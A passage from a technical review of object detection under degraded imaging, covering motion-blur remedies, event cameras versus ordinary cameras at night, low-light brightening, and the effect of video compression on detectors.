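**Deblurring** uses a network to restore the picture before an unchanged detector examines it, on the assumption that the original is too degraded to use. This nearly doubled the score for the 19-pixel path, but it recovered only 1.7 points for the longest path and lost 3 points on pictures that were already sharp. It was also 12 times slower.

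**Squint** tries to correct for the uneven detail in a blurred image. Blur removes fine detail only along its own direction, whereas a network is normally suited to images with similar detail in every direction. Sayed and Brostow shrank the image along the blur, extracted features, and stretched the features back. Although they gave the method the true blur kernel, which no real system would have, it scored no better than plain training on blurred images, so the imbalance is unlikely to be the main problem.

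**Preparing for unfamiliar images** in general was much less effective than training on blur itself. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training picture, recovered 5 points on the 19-pixel path. Another technique shifts the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals towards those of the incoming picture. It recovered almost nothing and lost 6 points on sharp images.

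**Changing the labels** is meant to correct boxes that don't line up with the blurred objects. If a simulated path starts at the object's original position and runs off to the right, the blurred object ends up to the right of its box, and the detector learns from the misplaced box. Centring each kernel on its average position fixes this, and in the table it adds about 6 points on both the 19-pixel and the 96-pixel paths. Sayed and Brostow find the same offset in COCO-C. They also tried enlarging each box to cover everywhere the object had been.

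**Specialist networks** divide the work by type of blur. One handled sharp pictures and short exposures, and three others each handled one kind of shake at long exposures. A small classifier chose between them and was correct 93% of the time. The specialists scored 4.6 points higher than the single blur-trained network on the longest path and recovered the 2 points lost on sharp images.

The best combination on the realistic footage added a form of AugMix to the short-exposure network. It scored 28.2 on GoPro, 32.6 on REDS and 36.4 on RealBlur, recovering about half of each gap. But the short-exposure network alone came within 0.3 points of it on all three. Presumably, the blur in these collections is too mild for the long-exposure specialists to help much. A system for similar footage could omit the classifier and the three extra networks.

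### Which box is the true one?

If an object 40 pixels wide smears sideways by 48 pixels during the exposure, its light covers a strip 88 pixels wide. Even if a detector outlines the whole strip perfectly, its box has an IoU of 40/88, or 0.45, with the original box, so at a threshold of 0.5 the scorer records a false alarm and a missed object. A smear of a given length lowers IoU most for small objects.

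A blurred object's location can reasonably be labelled as its position at the start of the exposure, its average position, its position at the end, or the whole strip it covers. A system that follows a moving person needs the latest position, because the middle of the smear is already out of date. For a system that must avoid hitting the person, the whole strip might be better. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur* uses the average position for its ordinary labels and the strip for its expanded ones. Annotators for *BOCCHI* (2026), a collection of 633 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of blurred regions, were also told to include all the visible smear.

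Expanded boxes gave the best scores in the table, and Sayed and Brostow consider them one of their two most important findings. Some of the gain probably comes from the scoring, because an error of a given number of pixels reduces IoU less for a larger box. The scores of 31.4 and 38.4 come from two networks performing different tasks, so the rise is weak evidence of how many more objects the second network finds.

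### Why deblurring helped only partly

When blur has completely erased detail, a deblurring network can only estimate it from similar training images. The result may look right but still mislead a detector. *SSMB* (2026), which covers finding trackable points in blurred images, argues against deblurring first because it adds artefacts under severe blur and is too slow for real-time use.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, offer an explanation for why small artefacts matter. They measured how strongly a restoration network and a detector amplify a slight change in their input. The restoration network amplified it by a factor of 1 to 3.5, and the detector's factor was nearly ten times as large. An error too faint for a person to notice can therefore grow as it passes through both networks until it moves a bounding box or changes an object's predicted class.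 The measurements used hazy images, so the factors may differ for motion blur.

The effect of deblurring also depends on how the detector was trained. For the detector trained on blurred images, deblurring the input first roughly halved its score on the longest path, from 31.4 to 15.9. It had learned to detect objects in blurred images, and deblurring introduced artefacts that weren't in its training data. Training it on deblurred images might have helped, but the comparison didn't test this.

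The type of blur probably explains another part of the result. The deblurring network had learned from GoPro's merged frames. On REDS, which also merges frames, deblurring raised the original detector from 24.4 to 31.8, about as good as the specialists. On RealBlur, with its genuine long exposures, the score slipped from 29.0 to 28.8. (On GoPro itself it collapsed to 2.2, yet on frames that Sayed and Brostow merged afresh from the same videos, scored with expanded boxes, it reached 26.7. The first figure looks like a processing fault.)

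### What newer networks recover

Detectors and deblurring networks have both improved a great deal. In *TaskGuard*, Pham (2026) blurred 200 COCO photographs at three strengths, restored them with the network Restormer and passed them to YOLO11s, a small detector from 2024. YOLO11s scored 50.6 AP on the restored images, averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds. Sayed and Brostow's Faster R-CNN scored only 37.0 by the same measure on sharp photographs, though on a different and much larger sample.

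Deblurring still increased YOLO11s's loss, the error measure used in training, on 7.8% of the motion-blurred pictures. Pham also applied a more practical test, which counts a restoration as harmful if it lowers the combined score for precision and recall or makes the detector miss more objects. By this test, 18% of restorations across motion blur, rain and defocus were harmful. TaskGuard is a filter that predicts whether a restoration will help and keeps the original picture if not. It reduced the share of motion-blurred pictures with a higher loss from 7.8% to 4.8%, but AP fell slightly, to 50.1.

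Speed is the bigger obstacle. Video at 30 frames per second allows about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. On one workstation graphics card, YOLO11s alone took 27 milliseconds per image, but deblurring and detection together took about 667, and adding TaskGuard raised the total to about 803.

Deblurring networks that use neighbouring video frames can be much faster. In *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion*, Hu, Huang and Ishikawa (2026) added simulated blur to drone video and ran the detector RT-DETR on it. The detector scored 21.5 AP on the blurred video. Four existing video deblurring methods raised this to between 29.2 and 33.8, and the paper's own method raised it to 35.1 at a reported 40 milliseconds per frame. The comparison doesn't include a score for the original sharp video, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost to blur was still missing after deblurring.

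The methods that restored pictures most faithfully also tended to give the best detection. But in one comparison within Hu and colleagues' system, a fixed setting came closer to the sharp original than an adaptive one (34.5 against 34.2 decibels), while the adaptive one gave slightly better detection (32.8 AP against 32.4). A buyer should therefore compare deblurring products by running the detector they plan to use on each product's output.

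How much accuracy restoration recovers also depends on what else is wrong with the image. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) reports that restoring artificially degraded drone images recovered 76% of the AP₅₀ that YOLO11s had lost. In *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026), where the tests include images with several kinds of damage, a different detector's score fell from 0.54 to 0.10, and the best restoration raised it only to 0.25, recovering about a third of the loss. The two papers use different images and detectors, but real night footage from a drone is likely to resemble the harder case, with several kinds of damage at once.

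Most of these gains come from simulated blur and will probably be smaller with a real camera. *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) cites evidence that networks trained on GoPro fail on real blur, and says that GoPro's supposedly sharp pictures often contain some blur themselves. *SloMoDeblur* (2025) merged slow-motion frames from a smartphone into more than 42,000 blurred pictures, and leading deblurring networks did substantially worse on them. Deblurring can still help with real blur. In *Research on the Influence of Camera Velocity on Image Blur*, Yang, Sang and colleagues (2021) drove a camera on wheels at up to 10 kilometres per hour and found that deblurring improved detection overall.

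Training on blur avoids the extra delay, and it also works for tasks other than detection. In *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025), including blur in about a fifth of the training pictures raised a vision-language model's score on reading measuring instruments from 88.9 to 95.2. The blur can also be simulated from the physics of the intended use. In *Vehicle Kinematics-Based Image Augmentation against Motion Blur for Object Detectors*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated each object's blur from the car's speed and the object's position, so near objects were blurred most. They report that this made three detectors more robust than existing blur training did, including in real driving tests.

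### Adjusting the camera

In *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023) changed the camera's settings while a robot was driving, whereas the remedies above use each frame as the camera delivered it. Their system, developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), estimates the blur and noise in each frame, looks up how the detector performs under that combination, and adjusts exposure time and gain towards a combination under which the detector performs better.

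The lookup tables come from a test beforehand. Wischow and colleagues added known amounts of blur and noise to images and scored detectors on each combination. They express blur as the share of contrast left in stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, averaged over the horizontal and vertical directions. They express noise as a standard deviation on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Here is part of the result, in AP:

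| Contrast left | Cars (YOLOv4), noise 1 | Cars, noise 5 | Cars, noise 25 | Pedestrians (Faster R-CNN), noise 1 | Pedestrians, noise 5 | Pedestrians, noise 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26.9 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 26.3 | 19.7 |
| 0.8 | 24.2 | 24.7 | 17.7 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.6 | 23.8 | 24.1 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 5.2 |

Pedestrian scores fall steadily as noise or blur increases. A fully sharp frame with noise of 25 scored 19.7, about the same as an almost noiseless frame blurred to 70% of its contrast (19.0). For this detector, a controller should accept a lot of noise to avoid moderate blur.

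The car scores differed in that, at a noise level of 5, YOLOv4 scored higher on slightly blurred frames (24.7) than on fully sharp ones (18.8). Wischow and colleagues offer no firm explanation and note that it is hard to tell what such networks learn. In a separate test of the newer YOLOv7, the car score ranged from 27.2 to 43.6 depending on the direction of a 21-pixel blur streak. Horizontal blur tended to do less harm, which they attribute to its being more common in the training photographs. The sharpest picture is therefore not always the best one for the detector, and the camera setting that works best for cars may work badly for pedestrians in the same frame.

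The right adjustment can therefore be either a longer or a shorter exposure. In a simulated village, the camera started with a 4-millisecond exposure, 3 pixels of blur and a noise level of 20. Based on the tables, Wischow and colleagues reduced the noise by cutting the gain to a quarter and lengthening the exposure to 16 milliseconds. Noise fell to 5, blur grew to 12 pixels, and YOLOv4's confidence in the two cars rose from about 0.25 to about 0.5.

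On a real four-wheeled robot in a dim car park, the system shortened the exposure instead. The camera began with fixed settings, including an exposure of 8 milliseconds, and the system estimated a blur of 15 pixels. Its target was 7 pixels, so it divided the exposure by 15/7, to about 3.7 milliseconds, and multiplied the gain by the same factor to keep the brightness constant. AP for cars rose from 47.5 to 60.6. The camera's built-in control scored only 26.1 there because it lengthened the exposure to reach a medium average brightness, without regard to blur.

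The gap between 26.1 and 60.6 is a good reason to check what an automatic exposure control is optimising before attributing poor results to the detector. The test was small, with about 200 labelled cars for each setting, one site and a constant speed. The real score rose by 13 points, although the tables imply almost no change. At low noise, they list a car score of 23.8 at a contrast of 0.6, near where the robot started, and between 22.1 and 24.2 at its target contrasts. Tables measured on one set of images may not give the optimum for another camera and scene.

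The blur estimate became unreliable at a sensor noise of 10 or more, because noise looks like fine detail and can make a blurred frame appear sharper than it is. Wischow and colleagues work around this by blurring the frame again by a known amount, which suppresses the noise, and then dividing the known blur out of the estimate. On the robot's small computer, the system took about three seconds before making its single adjustment, which is fast enough for a steady drive through a car park but far too slow for a sudden turn.

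### Discarding blurred frames

A robot with legs jolts its camera at every step, and the blur can come and go within a few frames. LOVON, a navigation system for such robots described by Peng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LOVON*, throws the worst frames away. It converts each frame to greyscale and applies the Laplacian, a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness. In its common form, the filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

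Laplacian = up + down + left + right − 4 × centre

The filter's output is zero over an even surface or a smooth gradient. At a sharp vertical edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 150, it is +100 on the dark side and −100 on the bright side. If blur spreads the jump over 10 pixels, the output is +10 where the ramp begins, −10 where it ends and zero in between. The squares of these values are a hundred times smaller, so blur sharply reduces the variance of the output over the whole frame. LOVON treats a frame with a variance below 150 as blurred and replaces it with the last clear one.

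Peng and colleagues had a robot walk towards a backpack, a chair or a person at 0.3 to 0.7 metres per second. The threshold raised the share of frames that counted as usable by about 15%. With the replacement frames and a moving average that smoothed the detector's confidence, the increase was 25%. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since a repeated clear frame can count as usable again without giving the robot new information.

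Search times are better evidence. When the robot had to find a backpack 6 metres away, filtering cut the average time from 83 to 33 seconds. For a chair, the time fell from 45 to 31 seconds. For a person, it stayed at about 26 seconds because the person was already easy to detect without the filter.

The threshold can reject a sharp frame. If the robot faces a plain wall with one door edge where the brightness jumps by 100, each row of the Laplacian contains one value of +100, one of −100 and zeros elsewhere. In a frame 640 pixels wide, the variance is 20,000/640, or about 31, so LOVON would classify the frame as blurred. Five such edges would raise the variance to about 156, and the frame would pass.

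Noise causes the opposite error. With the filter above, independent noise of standard deviation σ adds 20σ² to the variance, because the squared weights sum to 4 × 1² + 4² = 20. At σ = 2.8 brightness levels, this adds more than 150, so in poor light noise alone can make a badly smeared frame pass. A threshold set in a bright laboratory therefore needs resetting for a dark corridor. Peng and colleagues calibrated theirs by experiment for their own robots.

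Replacing blurred frames also means the robot acts on older images. At 15 frames per second, after ten blurred frames in a row, the image is two-thirds of a second old. A robot walking at 0.7 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time, which is tolerable when the target is a chair. A car at 20 metres per second would travel 13 metres in the same time.

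## Detecting vehicles and people at night and at speed

The remedies for camera blur in the previous section all use ordinary cameras, which must trade blur against noise in poor light. An event camera has no exposure time. Each pixel independently sends a signal, called an event, whenever the light falling on it changes by more than a set proportion. To measure how much this helps, Feng and Zhou ran detectors for both kinds of camera on recordings of the same real driving scenes.

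### How an event camera works

Each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event, and sends a new event when

|ln(Y_new / Y_old)| > θ

where Y is the brightness and θ a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.4. With θ at 0.3, the light has to rise by 35% or fall by 26%. A pale coat that reflects twice as much light as the wall behind it gives the same ratio at noon and under a street lamp, so in principle it triggers the same events. Feng and Zhou put the range of brightness that an event camera can handle at over 120 decibels (a million to one), against about 60 (a thousand to one) for an ordinary camera. The drawback is that a still scene under steady light produces almost no events.

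Event cameras can blur motion in poor light, although papers often say they have no motion blur. *v2e* (Hu, Liu and Delbruck, 2020) shows that their pixels respond more slowly when light is scarce. When a white bar moved across the view at 420 pixels per second, the smear at its edge was less than 1 pixel wide in bright light and about 7 pixels wide in the dark. Shot noise also triggers more false events in the dark. Still, the slowdown is mild. In an example from *Event-based Vision* (2019), a survey of the field, a thousandfold loss of light makes the pixels only ten times slower.

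### Two cameras with one view

The recordings come from the dataset in *PEOD* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The recording rig sits behind a car's windscreen and has a beam splitter, a half-reflecting plate that sends half the incoming light to an event camera and half to an ordinary one. The cameras have identical lenses, and a signal generator triggers them together. After calibration, the two images match pixel by pixel, so a box drawn on one also fits the other. Because the splitter halves the light reaching the ordinary camera, that camera's night footage is somewhat worse than it would be without the splitter.

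In normal light, annotators drew the boxes on the ordinary frames, but in poor light they used greyscale images that a neural network had reconstructed from the events. If they had used the dark frames, they would have missed many of the objects that the ordinary detector also misses, and its score would have been too high. But labels drawn from events have the opposite bias. If the car carrying the cameras is stationary and faces another stationary car with its lights on, the ordinary camera may record that car clearly while the event camera records very little. The car could then go unlabelled, and the ordinary detector's correct detection would count as a false alarm.

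Feng and Zhou sorted the 11,659 test frames by the brightness of the ordinary camera's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255. A frame is overexposed if at least 10% of its pixels are brighter than 250. Of the remaining frames, those with at least 95% of their pixels darker than 30 are low light, and the rest are well lit. A frame can therefore count as well lit even if 90% of its pixels are darker than 30.

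The rules also apply after the camera sets its exposure and gain, so the low-light group contains the frames that were still dark with this particular camera. A more sensitive camera on the same streets would have produced fewer of them. The group is therefore a hard test for the ordinary detector, but not quite a representative sample of night driving.

### Scores by lighting

The ordinary detector is YOLOv8x, the largest version of a 2023 detector, which Feng and Zhou trained further on PEOD. The best event detector, EvRT-DETR, is an image detector adapted to take the events of the last 33 milliseconds. Feng and Zhou merged the two detectors' results without extra training by pooling all the boxes and, where two boxes of the same class overlapped strongly, keeping the one with the higher confidence. The table gives AP averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds.

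| Lighting | Frames | Ordinary camera | Event camera | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 8,161 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Overexposed | 681 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Well lit | 2,817 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| All | 11,659 | 27.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 |

The frames come from only 24 test sequences, so Feng and Zhou resampled whole sequences to see how much the gaps depend on the choice of scenes. The 95% interval for the event detector's lead was 3.5 to 10.8 points in low light and −3.1 to 9.8 in well-lit frames, where either detector could therefore be better. The order in well-lit frames also depends on the confidence cutoff, which is 0.1 in the table. If every detection is kept, the ordinary detector leads in those frames by 44.9 to 42.4. The event detector still leads in low light, but by 3.2 points instead of 5.9.

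The overexposed group is small. Before its training on PEOD, YOLOv8x scored 37.8 on these frames (not shown in the table), far above the merged system's 26.0. Training raised its low-light score from 9.0 to 21.3 but lowered its overexposed score to 23.8, possibly because overexposed frames are rare in the training data. Anyone who retrains a detector for night work should therefore test it again on bright scenes. Most of the overexposed frames are daytime scenes with a white sky or a tunnel exit, where vehicles remain visible, so they don't test how a detector performs when the camera points at the sun.

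Merging helped least in the dark, where the ordinary camera added few detections. Of 37,790 objects in low light, 6,669 were found only by the event detector and 542 only by the ordinary detector. Merging boxes can recover missed objects but can't remove false alarms, and only 22% of EvRT-DETR's detections above the 0.1 cutoff were correct. Merging still worked better in poor light than the systems Cui and colleagues tested that combine the two sensors inside one network. The best of those systems scored 45.2 in normal light but 11.5 in difficult light, where the best detector using events alone scored about twice as high. This is probably because noise from the degraded camera image enters the network's shared calculation.

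*AdaFuse-Det* (2026) compares the sensors on a different set of low-light recordings. The ordinary camera had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single confidence threshold, of 48.5. The event camera scored 46.1, and a network using both scored 59.1. The event camera found more of the objects than the ordinary camera (57% against 50%) but raised more false alarms. This result and Feng and Zhou's both support using an event camera alongside the ordinary one rather than in place of it.

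### How much of the lead belongs to the sensor

The size of the event camera's advantage depends heavily on which detectors are compared. Cui and colleagues reported 23.2 AP in difficult light for an event detector called SMamba and 13.2 for their best ordinary detector. On Feng and Zhou's low-light frames, SMamba scored 19.4 and YOLOv8x, an ordinary detector, scored 21.3. The frames differ somewhat, since Cui and colleagues count overexposure as difficult light, but YOLOv8x is also much larger than any ordinary detector they tested.

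Training history matters about as much. EvRT-DETR had already trained on a large collection of event recordings made from cars, whereas YOLOv8x had trained on everyday photographs. When Feng and Zhou gave SMamba the same kind of pretraining as EvRT-DETR, its low-light score rose by 5.6 points, nearly as much as EvRT-DETR's lead over the ordinary detector. However, a third event detector, SATE, scored 24.8 in low light after training on PEOD alone, so some of the advantage does seem to come from the sensor. YOLOv8x may also have improved with more training, since it stopped at a five-hour limit after 15 passes through the data. A newer ordinary detector trained for longer on night driving might close much of the gap.

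The gap is widest for people. Feng and Zhou count an object as found if a detection of the right class has a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.5. By this measure, the event detector found 69% of people in low light and the ordinary detector found 38%. For people whose boxes cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, the figures were 30% and 3%. The fixed threshold exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary detector, YOLOv8x, tends to give low confidences even when it is right. In AP for people, the event detector led by only 27.6 to 23.0. In well-lit frames, the ordinary detector was slightly better (23.0 against 21.4).

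### Size, speed and brightness

AP combines results for near and far objects, and for fast and slow ones. To separate these effects, Feng and Zhou examined all 53,091 labelled objects in the test frames individually. They recorded each object's box area, the mean brightness of its frame and its apparent speed. They calculated speed as the distance the box had moved since the previous labelled frame, scaled to 33 milliseconds. They could measure it for 52,211 objects. The median was 4.5 pixels per frame, and 6.8% of these objects moved faster than 20.

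They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a detector finds an object while the other two stay the same. Size had by far the largest effect for every detector. For an object that a detector has a 50% chance of finding, a one-standard-deviation increase in speed (on a logarithmic scale) lowers that chance to 35% for the ordinary detector and 41% for EvRT-DETR. A one-standard-deviation increase in brightness raises it from 50% to 57% for the ordinary detector but only to 52% for EvRT-DETR.

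Among medium-size objects, with boxes between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels in area, the ordinary detector found 43% of nearly still objects in low light but only 19% of those moving faster than 20 pixels per frame. The event detector found 66% of the nearly still objects and 60% of the fast ones. In well-lit frames, the ordinary detector found 11% of the fast objects and the event detector found 39%.

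Those well-lit figures come from only 114 objects. By the usual formula, the 95% intervals are about 6–18% for the ordinary detector and 31–48% for the event detector. The formula treats the objects as independent, but several are probably the same vehicle in successive frames, so the intervals should be wider.

Feng and Zhou attribute the ordinary detector's decline in low light to motion blur from long exposures. This is plausible, since an object moving 20 pixels per frame, or about 600 pixels per second, would leave a 10-pixel streak during a 1/60 s exposure. But blur is a weaker explanation in well-lit frames, where the camera can use a short exposure and the ordinary detector still missed 89% of the fast objects. Objects also appear to move fast when they pass close to the car, where the edge of the picture often cuts them off. The regression doesn't account for this, so some of the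 effect attributed to speed may come from partial views.

### Darkening the same scenes

The low-light and well-lit frames show different streets, with different traffic at different distances, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of darkness alone. Feng and Zhou therefore took the six brighter test sequences and darkened them artificially by up to 7 stops, each of which halves the light. Because the objects and their boxes stay the same, any change in the score must come from the darkening.

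For the ordinary camera, they changed each frame in five steps:

1. Undo the brightness curve of the stored picture, so that pixel values are proportional to light again (linearise).
2. Convert the values to electrons, with 10,000 for a full pixel, and reduce the number to match the darker scene.
3. Add random shot noise, plus read noise of 5 electrons.
4. Amplify the result to restore the original brightness, with a gain of at most 16.
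5. Apply the brightness curve again and round to 8 bits, the 256 levels of an ordinary picture.

The table follows a pixel that starts with 2,000 electrons, and adds the share of its original AP that the ordinary detector kept.

| Stops darker | Electrons | Signal-to-noise ratio | Gain | Brightness after gain | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 44 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 250 | 15 | 8 | 100% | 87% |
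| 6 | 31 | 4.2 | 16 | 25% | 36% |
| 7 | 16 | 2.5 | 16 | 13% | 18% |

The gain runs out at 4 stops, and beyond that the picture gets darker as well as noisier.

Feng and Zhou simulated low light for the event camera by removing events from bright sequences. They based the reduction on a comparison of real frames, in which low-light frames were 6.7 stops darker than well-lit ones and had 38% as many events, excluding isolated events that were probably noise. In a second version, they also added noise events to keep the noise at its daytime level. At 6 to 7 stops darker, EvRT-DETR kept 77–80% of its AP in the first version but only 33–49% in the second.

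Noise makes such a difference because it does more harm when real events are few. In a separate test on the same sequences, removing 70% of the events lowered EvRT-DETR's score by 12.8 points, and adding about 10% more events as random noise lowered it by 4.3. Doing both lowered it by 28.8 points, more than the two separate losses combined.

The ordinary detector did better on real night frames than in the simulation. Its low-light score in PEOD is 54% of its well-lit score, compared with 18% to 36% in the simulation at the same darkness. Feng and Zhou suggest that the real camera could lengthen its exposure or raise its gain above their limit of 16, and that real streets have headlights and lamps, which a uniformly darkened daytime scene lacks. Their simulation also adds no motion blur, which a longer exposure would increase. The event detector keeps 65% of its well-lit score in PEOD, which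 falls between the figures for the two simulated versions. The simulation is good evidence that the ordinary detector loses accuracy faster once its camera reaches maximum gain, but it doesn't show at what light level a given camera will reach that point.

*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) applies a similar idea to person detection but starts from raw sensor data, so there is no brightness curve to undo. It also cuts large images into pieces instead of shrinking them, because shrinking distorts the noise.

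### From roads to construction sites

Feng and Zhou wrote for construction site managers, but PEOD contains only driving scenes. To partly make up for this, they rendered three construction sites in 3D software and ran the detectors on them without further training. In a sandy yard at night, cutting the floodlights to a tenth of their power lowered the ordinary detector's AP from 11.1 to 0.3 and the event detector's from 6.8 to 4.9. At a tunnel exit by day, the ordinary detector scored higher, with 13.7 AP against 5.5. In a yard full of steel reinforcement, the ordinary detector scored zero both by day and by night because it drew one false box over most of the frame.

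Both detectors score too low to be usable on the rendered sites, and the scenes contain no people, although worker safety is the paper's main concern. The camera rides on a moving vehicle in all three, as it does in PEOD. That motion makes even a parked car trigger events in an event camera, whereas one fixed to a mast would record very few from a worker standing still.

### Whether brightening the picture first helps

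Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving and tested them on night scenes from another dataset. Their mAP₅₀ fell by between 50% and 63%. Losses varied widely between classes. YOLO11m lost 22% on cars, 35% on people and 91% on trucks, but the night images contained only 22 trucks. Feng and Zhou's ordinary detector, which had trained on night footage, lost 46% between well-lit and low-light frames on the stricter AP.

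Brightening the picture before detection gives mixed results, which depend largely on what the detector was trained on. In *AMIEOD* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a YOLOv3 detector trained on dark photographs scored 76.5 mAP₅₀. Putting one of four standard brightening networks in front of it changed the score by between −0.8 and +0.6 points. Training the paper's own brightening system together with the detector raised the score to 82.1. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and the same system added only 0.5 to 2.7 points to three later versions of YOLO.

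Brightening helps more when the detector was trained only on daylight images. In *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026), YOLOv8m scored 0.28 mAP₅₀ on dark images and 0.67 on the same views in normal light. The best brightening method raised the dark score to 0.48, recovering about half the loss.

*DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brightening night images helps a detector, using real night images matched to daytime images of the same scenes. An automated car drove the same routes on a closed test field by day and by night, at about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur, and produced 9,538 pairs of images aligned to within centimetres. A YOLOv11 detector trained on everyday photographs scored 0.316 AP₅₀ for cars in the night images. Of six brightening methods, only SNR-Aware raised the score,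 to 0.363. The other five lowered it, one of them to 0.161, even though that method made the night images much closer to their daytime counterparts by the usual measures of image quality. Those measures therefore don't reliably predict whether brightening will help a detector.

The improvement was much larger when Wang and colleagues trained the detector on daytime images from the test field. It scored 0.166 on the raw night images and 0.550 after SNR-Aware processed them. The second score is probably higher than the detector would achieve on a new road. The parked cars stayed in the same places by day and night, and the researchers split the frames of each drive at random into training and test sets. SNR-Aware had therefore trained on daytime images of nearly the same views, and could have learned where the cars were.

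One reason for the modest gains is that a finished picture retains little brightness detail in dark scenes. In Feng and Zhou's low-light frames, at least 95% of the pixels share the 30 lowest of 256 brightness levels, and brightening only spreads those levels further apart. Raw sensor data records brightness in much finer steps. In *Dark-ISP*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the same detector on 8-bit and raw versions of a set of low-light photographs. It scored 59.1 mAP with the 8-bit pictures and 67.3 with raw data put through standard processing. Removing the noise first with a separate network gave 64.7, and processing trained together with the detector gave 70.4. Switching from 8-bit to raw data raised the score more than the specially trained processing did, but the switch has to happen at the camera, since many installed systems pass on only 8-bit video that an encoder has already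 compressed.

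## What video compression does to detection and classification

Video usually passes through an encoder before it reaches the detector. Surveillance cameras often share a radio link on which each has a fixed quota, so the operator caps the bitrate and the encoder discards detail to stay under the cap.

In *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms*, Aqqa, Mantini and Shah (2019) made an early measurement of how much accuracy detectors lose when video is compressed. They recorded thirty uncompressed five-minute videos with a fixed surveillance camera, indoors and outdoors, at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 30 frames per second. They then encoded each video in H.264 at four CRF settings, with the bitrate capped at 2, 1.5 or 1 megabits per second (Mb/s), and ran four detectors trained on COCO. The table gives the percentage of mAP₅₀ that each detector lost.

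| Detector | CRF 29, 2 Mb/s cap | CRF 35, 2 Mb/s | CRF 41, 2 Mb/s | CRF 47, 2 Mb/s | CRF 29, 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.5 | 38.2 | 54.0 | 78.2 | 38.7 |
| RetinaNet | 21.8 | 29.1 | 49.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| SSD512 | 16.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 | 69.3 | 23.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 33.9 | 55.4 | 23.0 |

Lowering the bitrate cap to 1 Mb/s reduced accuracy further at CRF 29 but barely changed it at CRF 47, presumably because video at CRF 47 already needs less than 1 Mb/s.

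These detectors are obsolete. Aqqa and colleagues also had no hand-drawn labels, so they treated each detector's output on the uncompressed video as the truth. A doubtful detection that disappears after compression therefore counts as a loss even if it was wrong, and a real object found only in the compressed version counts as a false alarm. The losses would probably be smaller if measured against hand-drawn labels, at least under mild compression.

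At the strongest compression, YOLOv3 scored 0.444 out of a possible 1. Ignoring badly placed boxes would have raised the score to 0.454, also ignoring confusions between classes to 0.492, and also ignoring false alarms on the background to 0.511. The remaining 0.489 came from objects that the detector missed or reported with too little confidence. An operator who reviews only the alarms would see hardly any sign of these errors.

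Compression reduced detection accuracy most for small objects. Between the mildest and the strongest compression, AP fell from 0.74 to 0.15 for the smallest tenth of trucks and from 0.92 to 0.72 for the largest tenth. For people, it fell from 0.85 to 0.50 for the smallest tenth and from 0.98 to 0.90 for the largest.

### How an encoder loses an object

At 1 Mb/s and 30 frames per second, the encoder has about 33,000 bits for each frame. H.264 divides a frame of this size into 8,160 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which leaves about four bits per block. That is enough only because most of a fixed camera's view repeats from one frame to the next. In *BLUE*, a paper on surveillance storage, Baid, James and colleagues (2026) explain that an encoder can mark a block as "skip" when it closely matches the prediction from an earlier frame. The decoder then copies the prediction, so the block uses almost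 no bits.

A distant person may occupy a single block, and quantisation with a large step size removes the fine patterns that distinguish the person from a post. Quantisation also treats each block separately, so neighbouring blocks can end up with slightly different brightness, which creates a false straight edge between them. H.264 and later formats smooth these edges with a filter that can also soften real ones.

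Video encoders predict most frames from other frames, so an error in one frame can carry into the next. Suppose someone in a grey coat steps slowly in front of a grey wall. The encoder predicts bare wall, rounds the slight difference to zero, and the decoder shows bare wall. The next frame is then predicted from that image. The person can stay missing or smeared until the difference is large enough to survive rounding, or until the encoder sends a keyframe, which it codes without reference to other frames.

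Packet loss does similar damage, and the encoder can't adjust for it in advance. A lost packet can remove part of a frame, and the decoder typically fills the hole with pixels from an earlier one. Later frames predicted from the patched area inherit the error. With a keyframe every two seconds at 30 frames per second, one lost packet can spoil up to 60 frames. Delay can have the same effect as loss in remote driving, where video should arrive within about 100 milliseconds. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) found that switching between cells during a drive increased frame delay by up to 85%.

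### Why noise uses up the bits

Sensor noise differs in every frame, so subtracting one frame from another doesn't cancel it. If two frames have independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. Predicting a still scene from the previous frame can therefore leave 41% more noise to encode than the frame itself contains.

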